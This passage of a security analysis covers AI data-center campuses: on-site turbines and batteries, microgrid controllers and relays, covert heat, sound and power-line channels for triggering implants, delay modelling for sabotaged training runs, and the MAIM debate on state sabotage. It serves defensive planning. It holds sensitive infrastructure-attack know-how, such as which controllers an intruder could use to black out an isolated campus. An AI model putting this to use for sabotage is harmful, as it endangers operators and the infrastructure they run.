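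On November 29, 2026, Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 was connected to TVA's grid and would receive almost a gigawatt more power. TVA welcomed the connection but gave no figure, and its last documented approval was for more than 100 megawatts, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026). Focal News' *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026) reports "more than two dozen" turbines, far below the regulators' count. That figure may be old, because the company had acknowledged fewer than half as many turbines as the regulators found.

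On-site gas has a smaller role at Stargate's campus in Abilene, Texas, which the developer Crusoe is building for Oracle and OpenAI. Plans in 2025 called for a gas plant of about 360 megawatts, less than a third of the campus's full load of about 1.2 gigawatts. SpaceX has proposed a campus in Cochise County, Arizona, that could need up to 6 gigawatts. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026) reports that gas turbines may supply it until the grid can.

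Developers build on-site plants mainly because connecting to the grid takes too long. Song and colleagues report that a data center typically takes 18 to 36 months to build, while expanding the grid takes five to ten years. They put the wait from planning to connection at seven years in Virginia and two and a half in Dallas. The energy-data firm Cleanview, cited by Gaffney, estimates that an AI data center earns $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, a one-gigawatt campus that opened a year late would lose at least $10 billion in revenue.

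Some grid operators also require or reward on-site power. Since December 2025, Ireland has required data centers of 10 megavolt-amperes or more to have generation on site or nearby. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, plans a faster route for customers that bring their own generation.

### The power swings of a training run

In a large training run, thousands of processors alternate between calculating at the same time and exchanging results, which uses less power. The campus's total demand can therefore swing widely within seconds or less. Grid operators limit such changes. Song and colleagues report that the operator in Alberta allows a large customer's demand to change by only 10 megawatts a minute, and the Danish operator allows up to 60.

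Gas turbines cannot adjust their output as quickly as processors change their power demand, and repeated swings in demand strain them. *xAI Got Permits for 15 Turbines and Ran 35* (Owen, 2026) summarizes a CNBC film's claim that xAI had to give up running Colossus without grid power because the load was "blowing out" its turbines. This account is secondhand and lacks engineering details, and the Southaven turbines supplied Colossus 2 for months before it joined the TVA grid. Both could be true if batteries absorbed enough of the swings at Colossus 2.

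Operators use batteries because a battery's inverter can change its output in a fraction of a second. The battery charges when the processors' demand drops and discharges when it rises, which keeps the load on the turbines or the grid steadier. At a campus that relies on batteries this way, a battery failure could stop a training run even if every turbine still works.

An attacker could also use the computers to cause swings in power demand. *Experts warn hackers could shut down entire power grids* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports a warning that hackers might do this to public grids using hijacked cloud accounts. On an isolated campus, the attacker would need access to the job scheduler. The operator can reduce the danger with rack power supplies that limit how quickly demand changes, regardless of what the software does.

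The swings also complicate protection. EPRI notes that relays have difficulty distinguishing between a generator's separation from the grid and a large change in load. An AI campus produces large load changes all day, so a sensitive relay could stop its generators unnecessarily, while a less sensitive one could miss a real separation. Smoothing the load with batteries would help the relay as well as the turbines.

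### What turbines and batteries add to the controls

A gas turbine's controller adjusts the fuel to keep the speed steady and shuts the turbine down if it runs too fast, overheats or vibrates too much. An intruder with access to the controller could probably stop the turbine. Damaging it would be harder, because some protections, such as those against overspeed, often work separately from the main controller.

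Turbine makers commonly offer maintenance contracts with remote monitoring. Sensors send temperature, pressure and vibration readings to the maker's engineers, who compare them with readings from similar machines and may spot a failing bearing long before it stops the turbine. This helps a site with dozens of turbines and few specialists. But if the maker can also change settings over the same connection, someone who breaks into the maker's network could reach the turbines of many customers.

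Temporary turbines raise another problem. According to Owen, xAI leased the ones it first used at Colossus, and a leasing company has its own reasons to monitor its property. Leased machines may also arrive with passwords and modems from an earlier customer's site. The fleet may change several times a year, so the operator has to inspect each turbine when it arrives.

A battery container has a management system that disconnects cells when they leave safe limits, and an inverter that could contain an undocumented radio. Battery makers often require a connection to install updates and check that the owner has met the warranty terms. Tesla can update its Megapacks over the internet. If all 720 containers at Colossus 2 run the same software, one faulty or malicious update could disable the whole battery. Musk runs both Tesla and SpaceX, so Tesla is unlikely to sabotage the site, but an intruder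 could still misuse its update system.

Most inverters follow a voltage that another source provides, so a campus running apart from the grid needs at least one source to set the voltage and frequency for the rest. That source can be a turbine or a specially programmed battery inverter, called a grid-forming inverter. A plant that relies only on grid-forming inverters would lose power if a flaw in their shared software stopped them all.

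The microgrid controller coordinates all this equipment. It measures the campus's demand, selects which turbines run, and controls when the batteries charge. It may also disconnect the campus from the grid, reconnect it, and switch off less important equipment when power is short. No other device on the campus can control as much of the power supply, so an intruder who reached it could, for example, start charging the batteries during a shortage or send stop commands to several turbines.

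### Running apart from the grid

Generators have to match demand continuously. If demand exceeds supply, the shortfall slows the rotating machines and the frequency falls. The standard equation in EPRI's study gives the initial rate of change, which can be written as

*R* = *P* × *f* / (2 × *E*),

where *P* is the difference between the power going into the generators and the power the load takes out, *f* is the normal frequency, and *E* is the energy stored in all the rotating machines.

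Suppose a controller wrongly stops a 100-megawatt turbine at a one-gigawatt campus running alone. The campus loses a tenth of its supply, while the same loss would be a tiny part of a large grid's. If the public grid's machines store 300 times as much energy as the campus's, the frequency will also fall 300 times as fast as it would if the campus were connected to the grid. The remaining turbines may be unable to replace the lost power in time. Their protection would then disconnect them to prevent damage, and the whole campus would lose power.

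A battery can cover the gap if it has enough charge and its inverters respond correctly. But it stores no energy in a spinning rotor, so its help in the first moments depends entirely on software. A false charge reading could lead the operator to wrongly believe that the campus can survive a turbine failure.

Alrich points out that the grid has enough redundancy that losing one generator, even a very large one, would cause at most a short local outage. An isolated campus with only a few large generators lacks that redundancy. The power industry's security standards, which he credits with much of the improvement since 2007, also may not apply to a plant that serves only one customer.

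### Whether on-site power makes a campus safer

On-site power still has security advantages. A campus with its own plant could have kept running through the 2015 attack on Ukraine's electricity distributors. The operator can inspect the plant, guard it and choose who services it, but can't do any of this at a utility's distant substations. A battery can also carry the load through a brief voltage drop like the one that shut down Microsoft's chillers near Sydney.

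A plant with many small turbines is less vulnerable to ordinary breakdowns. If one of the 69 machines at Southaven failed, the plant would lose about 1.4 percent of its capacity. But if all the turbines used the same controller model, an attack on that model could stop them all at once.

The table compares different mixtures of turbines at a hypothetical campus that needs 1,000 megawatts. In each mixture, every make supplies an equal share, and an attack disables all the turbines of one make.

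| Makes of turbine | Power left after the attack if the plant has 1,200 megawatts | Capacity needed to keep all 1,000 megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| One | None | No amount is enough |
| Two | 600 megawatts | 2,000 megawatts |
| Three | 800 megawatts | 1,500 megawatts |
| Four | 900 megawatts | 1,333 megawatts |

Adding a second make of turbine helps most, because the campus can then continue at reduced speed instead of stopping. Going from three makes to four reduces the spare capacity needed by only 167 megawatts, and it requires another set of parts and another contractor with access. These figures assume that the remaining turbines keep running after the sudden loss of the others, which depends on the batteries and on how quickly the campus can reduce its load.

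A grid connection can replace the power from one make of turbine. Colossus 2 may now be safer than when it relied on turbines alone, if the grid can supply nearly a gigawatt, as Musk says. But the connection also brings back the risk of joining two power sources out of phase. The power plant and the utility usually belong to different companies, and Zeller notes that the plant often has no signal showing whether the utility's breaker is open or closed.

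A campus that burns gas also depends on an outside supply, which usually arrives through a pipeline that another company controls. The campus can't easily store enough gas to last more than a short time. During the Texas winter storm of February 2021, gas-fired power stations lost fuel while the grid was short of power. Turbines that can also burn diesel from a tank on site would give the operator more time if the gas supply failed.

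A campus with both a grid connection and its own power plant is probably harder to shut down than one with only one of them, as long as no single controller or supplier can disable both. A campus that runs only on its own off-grid plant may be easier to shut down than an ordinary grid-connected one if the plant's turbines all come from one manufacturer and stay permanently connected to it.

### Design choices that decide the balance

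The relays matter most for preventing physical damage. The operator can set them from a directly connected computer, then disable changes over the network. Zeller also recommends a second relay to supervise the main one. It should have a different password, a separate secure location and no communications link. An intruder who controlled the first relay could still cut the power by opening the breaker, but could not close the breaker out of step. The operator should agree with the utility to protect the utility's breakers in the same way.

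Turbines can share the load without a microgrid controller. With droop control, each machine uses only its own measurements to increase its output when the frequency falls and reduce it when the frequency rises. The controller then makes only slower adjustments, and the plant can keep running if staff disconnect the controller. Each turbine and battery should also have its own limits on output, charging and the number of restarts, which the controller cannot change.

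Separate relays can protect the campus from a sudden power shortage by disconnecting part of the computing load when the frequency falls too low. The training run would lose its progress since the last checkpoint, but the chillers and the remaining servers would keep power. The operator should set the cooling pumps to disconnect last, since liquid-cooled processors overheat within seconds without them.

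The operator can monitor the turbines and batteries without giving their makers standing remote access. Staff can record the makers' usual sensor readings on site and send the makers a copy on a disk or through a data diode. This delays the makers' advice and might let a problem go unnoticed for longer, so the site needs its own specialists to watch for urgent problems. The readings also show when the campus was using the most power. An operator that wants to keep this secret can wait some weeks before sending the readings or hire the maker's engineers to work on site.

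The operator has to negotiate these terms before buying, because the maker may otherwise refuse to honor its warranty on a disconnected machine. A large customer can probably get them, but a company that takes whatever turbines are available to open sooner has less bargaining power.

Splitting the battery into blocks, each with its own controller and spaced apart to keep fire from spreading, limits how much one bad update or failed controller can disable. At least one block should come from a different maker, and staff should check its charge with an independent meter.

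The operator needs to rehearse separating the campus from the grid and restarting the plant after a complete blackout. A turbine needs outside power to start, normally from a battery or a small diesel generator, and staff may discover that the starting equipment depends on the controller they have just disconnected. The first rehearsals should happen before an important training run begins, since a mistake could stop the run.

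## Laboratory signaling through power lines, sound and heat

An attacker who has hidden an implant in an isolated campus needs a way to control when it acts. The attacker could preset a date, hide a cellular radio or use a covert channel, which passes information through something not meant to carry it, such as heat, sound or the power a computer draws.

Most research on covert channels concerns theft, in which malware on an isolated computer sends secrets out. A saboteur needs to send a signal in, and a command might contain only a few dozen bits. The weights of a large AI model, the numbers it learns in training, can fill a terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A channel too slow for stealing weights may therefore be fast enough for sabotage.

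### How long a command takes

The time needed to send *n* bits at a rate of *r* bits an hour is

*t* = *n* / *r*.

The slowest channels, at 10 bits an hour, could carry a command but not a model's weights. A 40-bit command would take four hours, while a terabyte would take more than 90 million years.

A shorter command would arrive sooner but would be more likely to occur by chance. A brief power cut could serve as a one-bit signal, but power cuts also happen by accident. If a room's temperature fluctuated at random and an implant read 10 bits an hour from it, a particular 10-bit command would appear about every four days, and a particular 40-bit command about every 12 million years.

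A thief who had already stolen an encrypted copy of the weights could still use a slow channel to steal the 256-bit encryption key, which would take about 26 hours at the same rate. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI companies from the most capable states, proposes a physical limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, but such a limit would not stop a short command from coming in.

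### What the experiments achieved

Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel ran most of the main experiments. The one most relevant to sabotage, *HVACKer* (Mirsky, Guri and Elovici, 2017), considers an attack on a building whose air conditioning is connected to the internet but whose computers are not. An attacker who took over the air conditioning could send commands by changing the room's temperature, and malware already on a PC could read them from the PC's temperature sensor. The team tested the signal, but not the break-in, in a small office with the PC three meters from the air conditioner. Sending a 134-bit message took about three and a half hours. The team expected an attacker to do this at night, when nobody would be there to feel the temperature change.

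Heat can also carry commands between computers. *BitWhisper* (Guri, 2015) describes two PCs side by side, one of which ran a heavy workload to warm the other. A command sent this way made the second PC aim and fire a toy rocket. Some offices have such pairs because staff need one computer for the isolated network and another for the internet. When the PCs were more than 40 centimeters apart, the second detected no change.

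The French agency ANSSI independently studied inbound signals. In *Air-gap Limitations and Bypass Techniques*, Kasmi, Lopes Esteves and Valembois (2015) used electromagnetic interference to make a PC's temperature sensor give false readings, which malware on the PC could interpret as a message. They expected a rate of 2.5 bits a second and found that building wiring could extend the range. Stronger interference sped up the fans and in one case restarted the computer, which could reveal the attack. Their work supports the general idea of commanding malware across an air gap, but it does not confirm the Ben-Gurion figures because it used a different method.

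The other experiments sent data out. In *Fansmitter* (2016), Guri, Solewicz and colleagues used malware to vary the speed of a PC's fans so that an infected phone in the same room could pick up the change in noise. *Mind The Gap* (2024), a survey of such methods, lists similar work with the fans on graphics processors, the type of chip that trains most AI models. *POWER-SUPPLaY* (2020) describes using a computer's power supply to produce sound.

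In *PowerHammer*, Guri, Zadov and colleagues (2018) varied a PC's power draw by changing its processor's workload. They measured the changes at the PC's own cable and at the electrical panel that supplied the floor. Electrical noise from other equipment on the panel cut the usable data rate there to a hundredth of the rate at the cable, and 4.2 percent of the bits were still wrong. If the errors were independent, a 40-bit message would arrive intact only about 18 percent of the time, although the sender could repeat it.

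The table is laboratory history, since all these results date from before 2025.

| Signal and year | Direction | Needed beforehand | Distance | Rate | Time for 40 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat between two PCs, 2015 | In or out | Malware on both PCs | Up to 40 centimeters | 1 to 8 bits an hour | 5 to 40 hours |
| Heat from an air conditioner, 2017 | In | Malware on a PC and control of the air conditioner | 3 meters | 40 bits an hour | 1 hour |
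| Electromagnetic interference, 2015 | In | Malware on a PC and a transmitter | 5 meters or more | 2.5 bits a second (expected) | 16 seconds |
| Fan noise, 2016 | Out | Malware on a PC and a phone | 8 meters | 600 bits an hour | 4 minutes |
| Power draw at the floor's panel, 2018 | Out | Malware on a PC and a sensor at the panel | PC to panel | 10 bits a second | 4 seconds |
| Power draw at the PC's cable, 2018 | Out | Malware on a PC and a sensor on the cable | At the cable | 1,000 bits a second | 0.04 seconds |

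Even the fastest of these channels would take about 250 years to send a terabyte. A thief with sensors on the cables of a thousand infected computers could collect that much in three months, but someone with that much access could more easily carry a disk out of the building.

Every experiment required malware on the isolated computer before any signal could pass. A covert channel therefore gives some control over the timing of an attack to someone who has already compromised a device on the campus, but it does not provide that initial access.

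### How the signals would fare on a real campus

The fence of a large campus may be hundreds of meters from the computer halls, too far for heat or fan noise to carry a signal. The attacker would need a transmitter inside, and the cooling system could serve as one if its BMS still had an outside connection. But an attacker who controlled the cooling could turn it off, so signaling through it would be useful only for other purposes, such as telling malware on the servers to delete files, alter data or switch off a security measure. Mirsky and colleagues list all three as possible commands.

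The researchers planned to repeat their experiment in a server farm. The office result may not transfer, because PCs with open cases responded more slowly, and the researchers expected open server racks to do the same. Ordinary office work also barely affected the sensor they used, whereas AI servers produce far more heat. In a liquid-cooled hall, a change in coolant temperature would reach thousands of servers at once, but the computing load would also keep changing their temperatures.

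Fan noise is an even less promising channel for signaling. Guri and colleagues tested it in a laboratory with seven workstations and a running air conditioner, and warned that louder surroundings would reduce the transmission rate. A computer hall, which may have thousands of fans, is likely to be louder. The researchers suggested water cooling as a defense but thought it impractical for wide use. AI campuses have since adopted liquid cooling for other reasons, so many of their processors no longer need a fan.

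The power-line signal fades slowly, losing about nine-tenths of its strength per kilometer of wire, so noise is a greater obstacle than distance. Guri and colleagues found that heavy calculations on the same computer sharply increased the errors, and AI processors do heavy calculations most of the time. Song and colleagues note that the converters and batteries between a server and the utility's lines also change how the computing load appears to the grid. One server's signal would therefore probably be impossible to pick out at the edge of the site.

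Malware in the job scheduler could produce a much stronger signal by varying the power draw of the whole cluster. Batteries would smooth out some of the variation, and engineers would probably notice the effect on the training run. The attacker would also be using valuable access to the scheduler just to send out a few bits.

For sabotage, it matters more whether a signal from outside could reach an implant in the power or cooling equipment itself. The experiments used ordinary computers as receivers, not UPS units or chiller controllers. UPS units and chiller controllers may be better suited because they must constantly measure voltages, temperatures or pressures. Some utilities have long switched customers' water heaters by sending commands over their power lines, so a receiver designed for the purpose can work over long distances. An implant could contain such a receiver, though the attacker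 would also need access to the utility's equipment or to a line near the campus.

Chillers without a UPS may be more exposed than servers to this kind of signal, because they receive utility power with less conditioning.

### Power conditioning, shielding, separation and monitoring

Power conditioning removes disturbances from the electricity supply, using filters, special transformers or a UPS. A UPS that always converts the supply to direct current and back also weakens signals in both directions, although the UPS itself remains exposed to the incoming line. A filter has to match the signal's frequency, and Guri and colleagues point out that most commercial filters work at higher frequencies than their power-line signal did. They also note that a filter at the floor's electrical panel does not stop a sensor on a computer's own power cable from picking up the signal.

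Conditioning a chiller's whole power supply would be expensive, but its controller uses very little power and could run from its own small UPS. This would help only if the controller had no other connection to the chiller's main supply. Many controllers measure that supply to protect the motor, and an implant could use the same measurements to receive signals.

Metal shielding weakens both electromagnetic interference and signals from a hidden radio. According to In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, the highest level of protection requires shielding on all six sides, special doors, electrical filters, and treatment of every opening for a pipe or cable. Shielding does not stop heat, and *BeatCoin* (2018) reports that malware can leak data through magnetic fields even from inside a Faraday cage (a shielded enclosure), though these fields fade quickly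 with distance.

Separation is cheaper and works against most laboratory methods. An operator can ban phones and microphones from the computer halls, lock the electrical rooms, and keep isolated computers far from connected ones. The most important step is to isolate the cooling controls as well as the computers. Mirsky and colleagues recommend isolating any network that shares a building with an air-gapped one, because they doubt that a firewall would stop a determined attacker.

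Monitoring is less reliable. Independent sensors could reveal the temperature repeatedly rising and falling in a hall where it should stay steady, but cooling software that constantly adjusts its set points would make the pattern harder to spot. Noise on power lines similarly makes signals there harder to detect, and sound detectors produce false alarms.

Security software could look for programs that read a server's temperature sensors unusually often. This method would not work on a chiller controller, which has to read its sensors all the time. *POWER-SUPPLaY* also warns that malware can evade such software, partly because sending a signal may require only ordinary processor instructions.

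An operator could also hide signals by running random calculations on the servers, but the wasted computing time would cost far more on an AI cluster than in an office. Looking for the receiver is probably better. Every inbound channel needs code or hardware to interpret the signal, and teardowns and comparisons with an approved program might find it before anyone sends a command.

### TEMPEST and inbound signals

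The US government's rules on signals that escape from electronic equipment are known as TEMPEST. NIST's glossary entry *TEMPEST* defines the term as the "investigation, study, and control of unintentional compromising emanations" from telecommunications and information systems. For example, the cable to a computer screen gives off weak radio waves, and an eavesdropper who records them may be able to reconstruct the picture. A separate term, TEAPOT, covers emissions that an attacker deliberately causes equipment to give off, such as the fan noise in the Ben-Gurion experiment.

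*RED/BLACK Installation Guidance* (1995), from CNSS's predecessor NSTISSC, shows how the rules work in practice, though newer guidance has replaced it. It calls equipment that handles unencrypted secrets "red" and everything else "black", and keeps the two apart. Red equipment may need its own power circuits, with filters, isolation transformers or a UPS to keep secrets from leaking onto the utility's lines. A government specialist decides which measures a site needs.

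Many of these measures would also weaken an inbound signal, but the rules focus them on equipment that handles secrets rather than the cooling equipment a saboteur would want to reach. A chiller handles no secrets, so it counts as black equipment, which does not need power isolation under the guidance. The guidance also groups heating, ventilation and air conditioning with lighting as supporting services, separate from the sensitive equipment.

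The guidance also does not require power supply filters if a site has its own transformer in a controlled area and draws an average of at least 100 kilovolt-amperes. A 100-megawatt campus draws about a thousand times as much. The exemption presumably exists because an eavesdropper would struggle to pick out one computer's signal from such a large load. That reasoning is weaker for signals sent into the site, because an attacker can choose a stronger signal and repeat it until the implant receives it.

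The guidance sets different precautions depending on whether the controlled area around the equipment extends less than 20 meters, 20 to 100 meters, or more than 100 meters. An accidental leak is weak and fades before it reaches the edge of a large site, but an attacker outside can compensate for distance with a more powerful transmitter, as long as nobody traces it.

Current descriptions of secure rooms also emphasize signals leaking out. Fisher (2026), in *Modernizing the Secure Area*, says the most secure US government and contractor rooms keep radio emissions from escaping, and that all of them must meet Intelligence Community Directive 705, the main US standard for such rooms, by the end of 2028. Even these rooms may have limited shielding. In Compliance Magazine reports that the directive's construction details fall short of a National Security Agency specification.

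An operator that employs a TEMPEST specialist could ask for a second review that treats the plant as a possible receiver. The specialist would list what each controller can sense, which of those inputs someone outside the fence could influence, and how many machines the controller can stop. The review should start with UPS units and chiller controllers that measure the utility's supply directly.

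## How long facility sabotage would delay a training run

An attacker who triggers an implant in the power or cooling plant can stop a campus's computers. The delay to a training run depends on how much of the work survives and how soon the operator can repair the site or continue the run elsewhere.

### Checkpoints and routine failures

Training a large model takes many steps. In each one, the processors work through a batch of data, combine their results and slightly adjust the model's weights. A checkpoint records the weights, the figures the software uses to calculate the next adjustment, and the position in the training data. After an interruption, engineers load the latest checkpoint and repeat only the steps taken since it was saved.

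Large runs need checkpoints because something breaks every few hours even without an attacker. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's training run on about 16,000 processors was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Meta had planned 47 of these interruptions, so an unexpected one occurred about every three hours. Software handled nearly all of them, and only three required significant work by staff. The processors still spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training.

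Meta has since improved on this. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a more recent job on about 32,000 processors spent 95 to 97 percent of its time doing useful work. Only two of the job's 678 unexpected interruptions came from what Meta calls "system cooling".

The team found that at 100,000 processors, something fails every 18 minutes and a full restart takes up to 10 minutes, which leaves 44 percent of the time for training. Its solution is to divide the processors into 10 to 20 replicas, groups that each hold a complete copy of the model and train on different data. If one replica fails, the others continue. In a test on 98,000 processors, this reduced the interruption to three minutes, which would raise the share of time spent training to 80 percent.

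Each replica stays within one building, so this arrangement might also let a run continue after one building loses its cooling. But Salpekar and colleagues designed it to handle broken processors and servers, and suddenly losing a whole building would be a more severe failure.

A short outage delays a training run by only a little longer than the outage lasts. Meta writes a checkpoint to permanent storage every 100 steps, and a step takes about 20 seconds, so checkpoints are about 33 minutes apart and an unexpected stop loses about 17 minutes of work on average. If restarting takes ten minutes, a one-hour outage would delay the run by about an hour and a half, and a five-day outage would delay it by about five days and half an hour.

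### A 90-day run struck on day 36

Suppose a training run should take 90 days and an attacker strikes after day 36, when 54 days of work remain. The delay is

*D* = *w* + *L* / *s* − *L*,

where *w* is the number of days before training resumes, *L* is the remaining work in days at full speed, and *s* is the new speed as a fraction of the old one. For a slowdown that begins on the first day, *L* is the full 90 days.

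| What happens | Calculation | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| The site stops for five days and then recovers fully | 5 + 54 − 54 | 5 days |
| The site loses a quarter of its capacity for good | 54 / 0.75 − 54 | 18 days |
| The site is lost, and the run resumes elsewhere after 14 days at half speed | 14 + 54 / 0.5 − 54 | 68 days |
| A hidden fault slows the whole run by 5 percent | 90 / 0.95 − 90 | 4.7 days |

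If the operator loses the whole site, the training run is delayed by 68 days. Moving to a backup site accounts for 14 of those days, and running at half speed there accounts for the other 54. A faster backup site would therefore help more than a quicker move. At three-quarters speed, the total delay would fall to 32 days.

The operator could also return to the original site after repairing it. If repairs took 60 days, the backup site would complete 23 days' work by then. The original site could then do the remaining 31 days' work at full speed, making the total delay 37 days, not counting the time to move back.

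When the damage is permanent, the length of the delay depends on the date of the attack. Losing a quarter of the capacity would delay the run by 27 days if it happened on day 9, but by only three days if it happened on day 81. A five-day outage would delay the run by five days whenever it happened.

These figures also assume that a recent checkpoint survives. If a fire destroyed every copy, the backup site would have to start over, and the delay would rise from 68 days to 140. Keeping a copy in another location prevents this, but an isolated campus has an air gap partly to stop the weights from leaving. The operator would have to encrypt the copy, send it with a trusted courier and protect the backup site as strictly as the first. If the courier went once a week, the run could lose up to seven days of work, which would take 14 days to repeat at half speed.

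### Whether speed scales with capacity

Losing a quarter of a site's processors can slow training by less than a quarter, although the calculation assumes that speed is proportional to the number of processors. In Meta's figures, 32,000 processors with 96 percent useful time do as much work as about 31,000 that never stop, and 100,000 with 44 percent useful time do as much as 44,000. Tripling the number of processors therefore increased the useful work by only about 40 percent, and an attacker who disabled two-thirds of the 100,000 would slow the run by only about 30 percent. With Meta's replicas, the useful work would be closer to proportional to the number of processors.

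A facility failure can also delay training by more than the share of servers it disables. If one cooling loop served a few servers in every replica of the model, its failure would stop all the replicas at once, even though most of the processors still worked. Engineers would have to regroup the working servers into complete replicas before training could continue. An operator can avoid this by giving each replica its own cooling and power wherever possible.

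A company could also end the run early and accept a somewhat weaker model instead of making up all the lost time, or it could take processors away from its other work. Moving the run to a backup site would delay whatever that site was doing before.

### What a hidden slowdown achieves

A 5 percent slowdown that went undetected throughout a three-month training run would delay it by less than five days. If the slowdown began on day 36, the delay would be less than three days.

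Meta's experience suggests that engineers would notice a 5 percent slowdown. During the Llama 3 run, its engineers found that training speed varied by just 1 to 2 percent over the day because the processors slowed down in the midday heat. A slowdown present from the first day would be harder to recognize, because engineers would have no earlier speed to compare it with.

Equipment that works slowly is generally harder to diagnose than equipment that stops. *MCCL* (2026) reports that slowdowns last 72 minutes on average when caused by network congestion and can last much longer when caused by faulty hardware. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, had 5,948 problems in three months that gave no explicit error, about 13 percent of the failures counted. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that ByteDance still trained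 efficiently, with 97 percent useful time over three months on 9,600 processors.

Meta's diagnostic software finds a slow server by checking which processors keep the others waiting. If warm coolant slowed every server equally, no processor would keep the others waiting. Engineers could still find the cause by comparing the processors' temperatures and speeds with those measured when the site opened.

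### Spare parts and lead times

If an attacker only switches equipment off, staff may be able to restart it within hours, though they may take days to make sure it is safe. Replacing destroyed equipment takes longer, and the delay depends mainly on whether the operator has a spare.

Large transformers are usually the slowest to replace because manufacturers build many of them to order. WAPA waited almost two years for its Chinese transformer, and delivery times have lengthened since. Switchgear and large chillers usually arrive sooner but can still take many months. Harris and Harris say many critical data center components are on "multi-year back-order" but don't give a figure for each type. Waiting times vary with size, voltage and manufacturer, so an operator should ask its suppliers for delivery dates and update its recovery plan whenever they change.

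An outage could end before a new part arrives. The operator could rent chillers or generators, run part of the site, or take equipment from another campus under construction, which would delay that campus instead. Harris and Harris think the government could use special powers to shorten the wait for parts considerably. They also expect China to hold back generators and transformers in a race for advanced AI, and warn that buyers might mistake this for ordinary shortages.

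Spare parts for chillers and pumps are fairly easy to store. A spare transformer is large and expensive, but a company with several campuses could share one among them if all their transformers had the same voltage and size. Standardizing transformers conflicts with the advice to vary suppliers, but the company could do both by standardizing the passive core and windings and varying the electronics attached to them.

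### Whether the processors survive

Losing a few processors would barely delay a training run. If 1 percent failed permanently on day 36, the run would finish about half a day late, and if 10 percent failed, it would finish six days late. An attacker would have to destroy a large share of the processors to delay it by months.

Cooling failures have not usually damaged processors. After its outage near Sydney, Microsoft reported heat damage only to some storage hardware. That is indirect evidence about AI processors, because liquid-cooled racks heat up much faster when cooling stops. Before an important run, an operator could test a few racks by stopping their coolant under load and checking that they shut down in time and work afterward.

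Fire or leaking liquid could destroy far more hardware. The data center in Daejeon took 95 days to recover fully from its battery fire. Replacing AI processors could take longer, since factories in Taiwan make most of them and other companies are competing to buy them.

### Gladstone's estimate of six months to a year

The most frequently quoted estimate of a long outage comes from Harris and Harris of Gladstone AI, who visited a data center in November 2024 with former special forces operators. One of the operators described a physical strike that could destroy a key component for less than $20,000. When Harris and Harris asked the site's security lead how long it would take to get the facility back online, he answered, "A year? Six months at least."

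The report values the site at $2 billion, which makes the cost of the damage look very large next to the cost of the strike. But the estimate is a single security lead's spoken answer. He knows the site well but may not know how quickly the company could buy or borrow a replacement. The rest of his answer and a footnote to it are redacted, so readers cannot see which component he meant or whether he qualified the figure.

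The estimate is plausible for a large transformer without a spare. It is of little use for judging an attack through a controller, which would first have to cause comparable physical damage. Harris and Harris also report that simple, inexpensive additions could block the cheapest versions of the strike.

The authors told TIME about another attack, on a component at a similar data center, that would have closed the site for months if it had succeeded. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* does not identify the site or the component, so outsiders cannot check the account. The account supports the idea that some parts are critical, but it comes from the same authors as the first.

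An outage of six months to a year could delay the run by less time than that. In the example, the backup site would finish the run 122 days after the strike, before the original site reopened, so the delay would still be 68 days. Only a company without a usable backup site would have to wait for the repairs.

### Repeated attacks and lost confidence

An attacker who kept access to the plant could strike again. If each outage stopped work for five days, with the first on day 36 and another after every further 15 days of work, the run would have four outages and finish 20 days late. Investigating the first outage for a few more days can save time overall, as it might have at Petro Rabigh.

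An operator that no longer trusts its equipment may lose more time inspecting it, even if the attacker never returns. Suppose the campus has four cooling plants, each serving a quarter of the processors, and inspecting one takes ten days. Closing the whole site and inspecting all four at once would delay the run by ten days. Inspecting them one at a time would leave the site at three-quarters speed for 40 days, which also adds up to a ten-day delay. The second method needs fewer inspectors but would keep equipment that might be compromised in use for weeks.

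Engineers may also stop trusting the model. Faulty processors sometimes produce wrong numbers without reporting an error, and engineers could suspect the same after overheating or unstable power. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions caused by numerical problems to seven servers. The investigations took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 of the model's two trillion values suddenly became enormous. The team now has servers repeat identical training steps and compares the results, which should match exactly.

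If engineers could not rule out errors in the ten days of training before an attack, they would have to return to an older checkpoint and repeat those ten days. Operators should therefore keep some older checkpoints.

A rival might benefit from falsely claiming sabotage. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests that China could insert a back door into an American model during training, or just claim to have done so, and that the United States might then hesitate to use the model for sensitive work. The run might finish on time but produce a model that its owner does not trust.

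### Why a state might sabotage a rival's project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) argues that states would sabotage a rival's AI project before letting the rival achieve lasting dominance. The paper is concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, because a country that had it alone might overpower every other country or might lose control of it.

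"Superintelligence Strategy" calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The paper predicts that sabotage will escalate from covert tampering to open cyberattacks, and possibly to physical strikes. Its examples of targets for open cyberattacks include chip cooling systems and nearby power plants.

Critics doubt that such attacks could stop a determined country. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, points out that training could move to another facility and the owner could rebuild a destroyed one. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the AI safety institute MIRI, adds that developers can return to an earlier checkpoint, and argues that malware would have difficulty reaching enough hardware when different organizations run different equipment at many sites. In two tabletop exercises, teams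 playing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects. This slowed AI development but never halted it, though two exercises are a small sample.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that sabotage can be useful without stopping a project. It could slow a rival, signal that more attacks will follow, and force the rival to spend money on protection instead of research. They also argue that the largest data centers use too much power and give off too much heat to move underground easily.

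### Attribution and retaliation

An attacker also has to consider retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They think this might deter China from attacking an American AI project. They also doubt that countries could reliably identify an attacker that used AI to imitate another country's methods.

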